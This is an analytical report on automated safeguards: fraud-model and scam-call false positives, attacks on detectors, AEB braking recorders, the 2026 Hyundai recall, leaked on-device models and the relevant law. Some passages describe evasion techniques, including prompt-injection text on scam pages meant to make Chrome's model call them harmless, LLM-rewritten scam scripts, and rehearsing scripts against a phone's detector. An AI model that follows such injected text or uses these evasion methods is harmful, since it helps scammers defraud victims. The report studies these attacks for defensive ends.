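Fraud models flag many genuine payments because fraud is rare. In a 2017 paper on false positives in fraud prediction, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues cite estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Those estimates are rough and almost ten years old. The researchers have firmer evidence from their own test on 1.85 million transactions from a large bank, in which a model that used more of each card's history produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system.

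Warnings avoid most of this harm, but users can ignore them and make the mistake anyway. "Alice in Warningland" (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a field study, covered more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, perhaps because those were more often false alarms.

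Call warnings could easily have the same problem. Suppose one in 500 calls from unknown numbers is a scam, and a detector catches 80% of the scams but also flags 1% of genuine calls. Out of 10,000 calls, it would flag 16 scams and about 100 genuine calls. A user who learned that six out of seven warnings were wrong might well ignore the correct one too. A scam caller, unlike a web page, can also explain the warning away.

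One solution is to warn only in situations that rarely occur without a scam. In a UK pilot with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, Android warns users who open their banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller (Google, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*, 2025). Few people have a good reason to do that, so most of these warnings should be justified. The user can stop sharing and end the call with one tap.

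Most figures on scams stopped come from the companies that sell the products. Google says Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That figure includes every message or call that Android blocked or flagged as possible spam, so it doesn't measure how often the software was right. Sharma reports that another Google feature, which looks for callers impersonating the user's contacts, flagged more than a million suspected fake calls between June and December 2026. Google also says its app scanner found over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's store in 2025.

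Google also describes an IT professional in California who received a convincing call from someone posing as his bank. The phone's warning made him stop and check his account, where he found no suspicious charge. This shows that a warning can work on someone who is already partly persuaded. To show how often warnings work, Google would have to publish how many users continued after a warning and how many of them lost money.

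### Attacks on fraud models

Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested bank fraud models in "Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems" (2020), using two sets of real bank data. Simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the target system trained a substitute model and used it to design fraudulent transfers that looked ordinary. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the target system. Extra knowledge made little difference unless the attacker knew everything about the target. Keeping a model on a server therefore denies attackers the most useful knowledge but doesn't stop them.

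Rewording a phone scam can make it harder for detectors to recognize. In "Talking Like a Phisher", Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) used commercial language models to rewrite transcripts of real Korean phone scams without changing their meaning. This didn't require access to the detectors' weights. The rewritten scripts reduced the detectors' accuracy by up to 31%, and each took less than 9 seconds to produce. The detectors were fairly simple text classifiers, so the result doesn't show how Gemini Nano would perform. Language models have improved a great deal since then, which helps both the people writing scam scripts and the people building detectors.

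Bawa and colleagues name two possible attacks on Chrome's detector. In *prompt injection*, a scam page includes text that the model may treat as an instruction, such as one to describe the page as a harmless shop. In a timing bypass, the page looks harmless while Chrome examines it and shows the scam afterwards. The server can still catch the page from other information about the site, but it may have little, because these sites last less than 10 minutes on average.

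Extracting the model from a phone would make such attacks easier to prepare, and researchers have already extracted the model behind Android's nudity filter. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control only the model's input from those who alter the model file on the victim's device. Scammers who call or text strangers normally control only the input, but they could try to extract the model from an identical phone of their own. Huang and colleagues also warn that many published attacks on models on phones rely on strong assumptions about what the attacker can do.

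### Rehearsing a scam call

A scammer can practise without extracting anything. They buy a supported phone, turn on Scam Detection, call it from an unknown number and read out the script. If the phone warns at a certain sentence, they change the sentence and call again. With an extracted copy, a program could test thousands of versions overnight. If each version independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of finding at least one among 100 would be

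1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

Similar versions of the script would tend to fail together, so a real search would take longer. The script also has to keep fooling people, who interrupt and ask questions that take the conversation away from the rehearsed version. At some point the scammer has to ask for money, a code or access to the phone.

Protections that apply at that point, such as the settings lock, work regardless of how the scammer words the request. Android also hides one-time passwords in text messages from most apps for three hours, by which time most of the passwords have expired. But fixed rules have gaps too. A scammer who knows that a setting is locked only during calls can ask the victim to hang up first.

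Users can also switch protections off, and a scammer can ask them to. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes a three-hour pause for Advanced Protection, Google's strictest group of security settings, after which the protections resume automatically. A victim who pauses them for a scammer doesn't stay unprotected indefinitely, but three hours is more than enough time for a theft.

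The bank's servers receive information that the scammer can't recreate at home. Binar's overview of the new EU rules lists signals that banks will have to consider, including whether the customer is using an unfamiliar device or remote-access software, whether they are on a phone call, and how they type. A scammer can practise on their own account, but the bank would compare that session with the scammer's habits, not the victim's. The scammer also doesn't see the score, and each failed attempt leaves a record.

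A check on the receiving account is even harder for scammers to rehearse against. Under the new rules, banks will share the account numbers of suspicious recipients. If three victims at different banks report the same account, a fourth bank can hold a payment to it even if the call passed the phone's detector and the victim typed normally. The check doesn't protect the first victim to send money to an account, and scammers can switch accounts, though they have to keep finding or buying new ones.

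Scammers can still influence some of what the bank sees. They can tell the victim to hang up before opening the banking app, to use their usual phone and to split the payment into smaller amounts. These instructions slow the scam and may make the victim suspicious.

### Contesting a block

Someone who gets a false scam warning on a call can tap "Not a scam" and carry on. If Android ends a genuine call from a bank, the customer can call back on the number printed on their card. If Chrome wrongly marks a website as dangerous, its owner can ask Google for a review, and so can the developer of a blocked app. Those reviews matter more to a website's owner than to its visitors, because a small shop can lose most of its customers while waiting for one.

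When a UK bank holds a payment, it has to tell the customer why and what information would help it decide. The customer might send an invoice, or confirm that they have met the builder they are paying. If the bank comes to suspect the customer of fraud, it no longer has to share its concerns. A customer who thinks the bank acted unfairly can complain to it and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

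EU data protection law also gives people a right to human review of some decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a bank relies on its contract with the customer to make such a decision, the customer can ask for a person to review it, and can explain their side and contest the result. A declined €1,000 transfer might not be significant enough to qualify, but a blocked account that keeps someone from paying rent is much more likely to.

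Explaining a block in detail can also help fraudsters. If a bank tells a customer that it stopped a payment because they were on a call, the next scammer will tell the victim to hang up first. The bank can avoid much of this by asking for evidence that a genuine customer can easily provide, without revealing which signals raised the score.

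## Recording, recall and repair after the action

When nobody can approve an action beforehand, people have to review it afterwards. The device records what it sensed and did, and the maker searches the records and complaints for a pattern. If it finds one, its engineers change the software on every device of that kind. The fix comes too late for the first victim, and in cars it can take well over a year to arrive.

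### What a car's recorder keeps

Most new cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that stores readings such as speed and braking from the last seconds before a crash. NHTSA (2024) extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from two to ten readings a second, which gives 200 readings of each quantity instead of 10. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m between readings instead of 13.9 m, a short enough gap to show roughly when it began to slow.

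But these recorders are for crashes. Under the US rules, a recording starts when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Full braking at 8 m/s² changes the speed by only 4.3 km/h in that time. The rules therefore do not require a car to keep any record if it brakes from 100 km/h to a standstill for no reason.

### The proposal to record hard automatic braking

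While drafting its standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), NHTSA asked for comments on requiring cars to store key data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. It presented this as an alternative to the false-braking tests, which use a steel plate and parked cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, wanted the data and said that without it, determining whether and how far AEB was engaged in a crash would be extremely difficult. The supplier ZF suggested also storing the kind of object that triggered the braking. Consumer Reports supported recording too, but not as a replacement for the tests.

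Most of the carmakers that commented were opposed. Volkswagen said that judging whether braking was justified would usually require camera data, which most current vehicles could not process and store. Bosch, a supplier, made a similar point about recorders in general. Mitsubishi objected that without a clear definition of a false activation, there was no limit to what a car might have to record. Hyundai expected a heavy burden, a delay to the standard and no direct safety benefit.

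Volkswagen's objection is strong for a single event but weaker for a fleet. A log that lists a pedestrian 31 m ahead and then full braking looks the same whether the pedestrian was real or printed on a poster. But if thirty cars log a pedestrian at the same spot on the kerb at all hours, the maker can send someone to look. Storage also seems a temporary obstacle, since ten seconds of video at 5 megabits a second takes about 6 megabytes.

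The 20 km/h threshold would have excluded the typical Daimler event, which slows the car by about 8 km/h, and every event in a car that caps the speed loss at 20 km/h. It would also have excluded every case in which AEB failed to brake. The commenters said little about these omissions.

NHTSA dropped the idea but kept the tests. It said it could reconsider when it next updated the recorder rules, and that it could already demand any AEB data that makers collect. That power is useful only if the maker has collected the right data. When NHTSA required longer recordings later in 2024, it did not add AEB braking as a trigger for recording.

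### The Hyundai recall of May 2026

Hyundai's recall of its Tucson cars and Santa Cruz pickups shows how long the whole process can take. Hyundai's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers 421,078 vehicles from model years 2025 and 2026. The count later rose to about 423,000.

The fault was in the front camera's software, which Hyundai described as "conservatively tuned". The cars reacted to vehicles ahead earlier than drivers expected and sometimes braked suddenly. Hyundai had received 376 reports, about one for every 1,100 vehicles. In four of them, a vehicle following closely had hit the Hyundai from behind, and these crashes allegedly caused four injuries.

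| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Earliest of the 376 reports |
| January 2025 | Hyundai starts investigating after an owner's complaint |
| June 2025 | Hyundai reproduces the braking in its own test fleet |
| July–October 2025 | Hyundai collects data from cars over their wireless connections |
| September 2025 | NHTSA asks about complaints from Tucson owners |
| February 2026 | Hyundai tests prototype software |
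| March 2026 | The Ulsan factory starts installing revised software; Hyundai proposes a service campaign to NHTSA |
| 11 May 2026 | Hyundai decides on a recall, citing feedback from NHTSA |
| 17 July 2026 | Planned date for letters to owners |

It took five months to reproduce the fault and 16 months to decide on a recall. Some new cars left the factory with better software four months before owners of older cars were due to hear about it. Hyundai had told NHTSA that a recording requirement would bring no direct safety benefit, yet it spent months collecting data from cars on the road to study this fault.

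Hyundai estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Since all of them run the software, the figure presumably means the share in which a driver would notice the problem.

By 17 August 2026, dealers had repaired 29.15% of the vehicles, according to *Forward collision avoidance system may activate brakes unexpectedly* (2026), a copy of the US Department of Transportation's recall data. That is about 123,000 vehicles, so about 300,000 still had the old software a month after the letters were due.

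### Dealer visits and wireless updates

Hyundai's *Front View Camera Forward Collision Avoidance (FCA) Logic Improvement (Recall 302)* (2026) tells dealers to connect a diagnostic tool and load the new software, and allows 0.3 hours of labour for the repair. If a particular fault code appears, the technician also recalibrates the camera, which brings the total to 0.5 hours.

Getting the owner to the dealer is harder. US law does not require owners to have a recalled car repaired (GAO, *Vehicle Safety*, 2024). NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is generally around 87% for vehicles up to three years old, because their owners still go to the dealer for servicing. Older cars have often changed hands, so the recall letter may go to someone who sold the car years ago.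 One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

A wireless update avoids a trip to the dealer, and Hyundai already offers such updates for some Tucson software. A month after the camera recall, Hyundai recalled 96,310 Tucsons whose instrument display could go blank. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V400* (2026) lists both a dealer visit and a wireless update for owners who have opted in. The camera recall lists only a dealer visit, perhaps because the camera might need recalibrating. A failed update to a braking system is also worse than a failed update to a display.

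Wireless updates can spread a new mistake as quickly as a repair. Makers can limit the spread by updating a small share of the fleet first, but that works only for faults that appear often. If Hyundai built the recalled vehicles at a steady rate, it received about one report per 400,000 days of vehicle use. A trial on 1% of the fleet would have taken about three months to produce one report.

### Counting the unpatched vehicles

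The exposure to a software fault is roughly the number of unpatched devices multiplied by the time they stay unpatched. Suppose a share *c* of *N* devices gets the update after an average delay *m*, and the rest do not get it within the period *T*. The exposure is then

*N* × (*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *T*).

The table applies this to 423,000 cars over one year. It takes 87% from NHTSA's figure for newer vehicles. The other values are illustrative.

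| How the update reaches the cars | Updated within a year | Average delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer only | 87% | 4 months | 178,000 car-years |
| Wireless for 60%, dealer for the others | 95% | 7 weeks | 75,000 car-years |
| Wireless for all | 95% | 1 week | 29,000 car-years |

When every car is offered a wireless update, nearly three quarters of the remaining exposure comes from the 5% that never get it. With dealer repairs, the early months contribute the most exposure. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V105* (2026) covers an earlier Hyundai recall of 32,594 vehicles with failing displays. Dealers had repaired 25% of them by the first quarterly report, 71% by the second and 93% by the fifth. If repairs proceeded evenly within each quarter, more than half of the year's exposure fell in the first three months after the first count.

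In the camera recall, however, the wait before the letters probably mattered more than either. Again assuming steady production, the cars accumulated nearly half a million car-years between the start of Hyundai's investigation and the planned date of the letters. Wireless delivery would not have shortened that period. Tesla also had to know what to change before it could send its wireless updates, after which reports of false braking became rare.

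A hardware fault, such as the one in Abbott's glucose sensors, requires the maker to replace the part, however good its update system is.

### A leaked model as a fleet-wide defect

When an attacker extracts the model from one car, every car with that version has the same known weakness, even though nothing in the other cars has broken. It therefore makes sense for the maker to treat the leak like a defect in the whole fleet. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles over a security weakness after researchers took control of a Jeep through its mobile connection.

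The exposure formula needs two changes for a leak. Exposure starts on the date the attacker extracts the model, which the maker may never learn. The harm is also spread unevenly over the unpatched cars. An attacker who puts up a poster by a main road affects whichever unpatched cars pass it, so each update helps a little, but one who targets a particular driver needs only that driver's car to be unpatched.

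Replacing the weights is the obvious repair, but the attacker can buy the product too and receives the new model along with everyone else. If the maker replaces the model every *P* days and the attacker needs *d* days to extract it and craft new inputs, the attacker has working inputs for a share

(*P* − *d*)/*P*

of the time. With a new model every 90 days and an attacker who needs 10, that is 89%. Replacement therefore helps most when extraction has to start from scratch each time, or when the crafted input is an expensive physical object that someone has to build again.

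### Whether old crafted inputs fool the new model

The attacker may not have to start again, because inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that many images crafted against one network also fooled networks trained from scratch with different settings or on different examples.

In the tests described earlier, inputs made to fool one model also worked on a different developer's model at rates ranging from at most 11%, for forcing a chosen wrong answer on a phone, to 64%, for a fake stop sign. A developer's new version usually shares its structure and most of its training data with the old one, so such inputs may well carry over between versions more often than they did in these tests.

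Before releasing the replacement, a maker can craft inputs that cause errors in the leaked version, test them on the new one, and retrain it if too many still work. Adding such inputs to the training data makes the new model more resistant to them, but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary scenes.

### Giving devices different models

Another option is to stop giving every device the same model. Suppose a maker divides its fleet evenly among *K* versions. An input crafted on one version fools that version with probability *s* and each of the others with probability *t*. The share of the fleet it fools is

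*s*/*K* + *t* × (1 − 1/*K*).

If a fleet is split evenly among ten versions of a model, an input that fools the version it was built against 90% of the time (*s*) and each other version 40% of the time (*t*) fools 45% of the fleet. If *t* is only 5%, the input fools 13.5%. Adding versions cannot bring the share below *t*, so variation works only if the versions make different mistakes. An attacker who extracts several versions can also search for one input that fools them all.

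For cars, testing is the bigger problem. If each version needs 6.8 million km of driving without a false brake, ten versions need 68 million km. Phone makers could vary a scam detector much more easily, because it only warns the user.

Changing a model after release is technically possible. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts a model from a phone app, makes it writable, changes some of its weights and puts it back. The tool succeeded with 327 of 403 Android apps (81%). The changes add a watermark, a hidden response that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. A maker could give each batch of devices its own watermark, which might reveal where a leak came from.

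A watermark barely changes the model's ordinary behaviour, so it probably wouldn't stop crafted inputs from carrying over. This kind of watermark also makes the model give a set answer to a secret pattern, such as a small square in the corner of an image. That is harmless in an app that identifies banknotes, but in a braking system it would add a weakness that an attacker could find.

### Attacks that look like ordinary faults

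All of these repairs depend on someone noticing the attack. Hyundai received 376 reports of unexpected braking in 18 months, or about five a week. An attacker who made one car a month brake for nothing would have added 18 reports, and they would have looked like the rest, with the driver saying that the car braked for no reason and the dealer finding nothing broken.

Location data would reveal a poster that stops car after car on the same stretch of road, but it would help little if someone put up an object, caused one crash and took the object away. If the car saved its camera images, engineers could replay them through the software and confirm that the detector was wrong. They might still be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary error, because detectors also make mistakes on normal billboards and a crafted image need not look unusual to a reviewer.

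Medical device records have the same limitation. If someone falsifies a glucose reading on its way to an insulin pump, the pump's log shows a high reading followed by the right dose for that reading. Only a separate blood test from the same hour would show that the reading was false.

A missed action may leave even less to examine. A crash into a hidden obstacle at least gives investigators a reason to look, but they will often find a distracted driver, which plausibly explains the crash without an attack.

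### What the law requires

The rules differ by device and country, and most of them concern the maker's procedures rather than any particular decision.

| Rule | Applies to | Main duties | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Cars in the EU and other places that have adopted it | Assess cyber risks, monitor for attacks and respond within a reasonable time | July 2024 for all new cars in the EU |
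| UN Regulation No. 156 | The same | Protect updates from tampering, tell the user about them, and keep the car safe if one fails | July 2024 for all new cars in the EU |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | New applications for medical devices with software that can connect to the internet | Plan for vulnerabilities, provide updates and list the software components | March 2023 |
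| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | Allow human oversight; resist errors and attacks | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Regulation No. 155 lists the extraction of proprietary software as a threat, so carmakers have to consider it, but the regulation sets no deadline in days for replacing a leaked model. The United States has not adopted either UN regulation. NHTSA publishes voluntary advice on car security and relies on its power over safety defects. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free repair.

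The American medical rule is more specific about speed. Makers must fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. If the maker of an old implant does not apply for a change, the implant can stay outside the rule for as long as the patient wears it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and, where appropriate, interrupt it. It does not generally require a person to approve each action first, a requirement that would rule out a defibrillator. A sensible reading is that a doctor oversees such a device by setting its limits, checking its records and being able to switch it off. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to crafted inputs. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

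None of these articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

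Cars will not come under Articles 14 and 15 directly even in 2028. The AI Act lists them in Section B of its Annex I, a group of products for which the EU is to write similar requirements into each sector's own law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into that group, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices there too. Without that change, a learned insulin controller would have to meet both articles from August 2028. An implant that runs only fixed rules written by engineers would probably not count as an AI system. The Act also exempts fraud detection, including a bank's fraud model, from its high-risk category for credit scoring.
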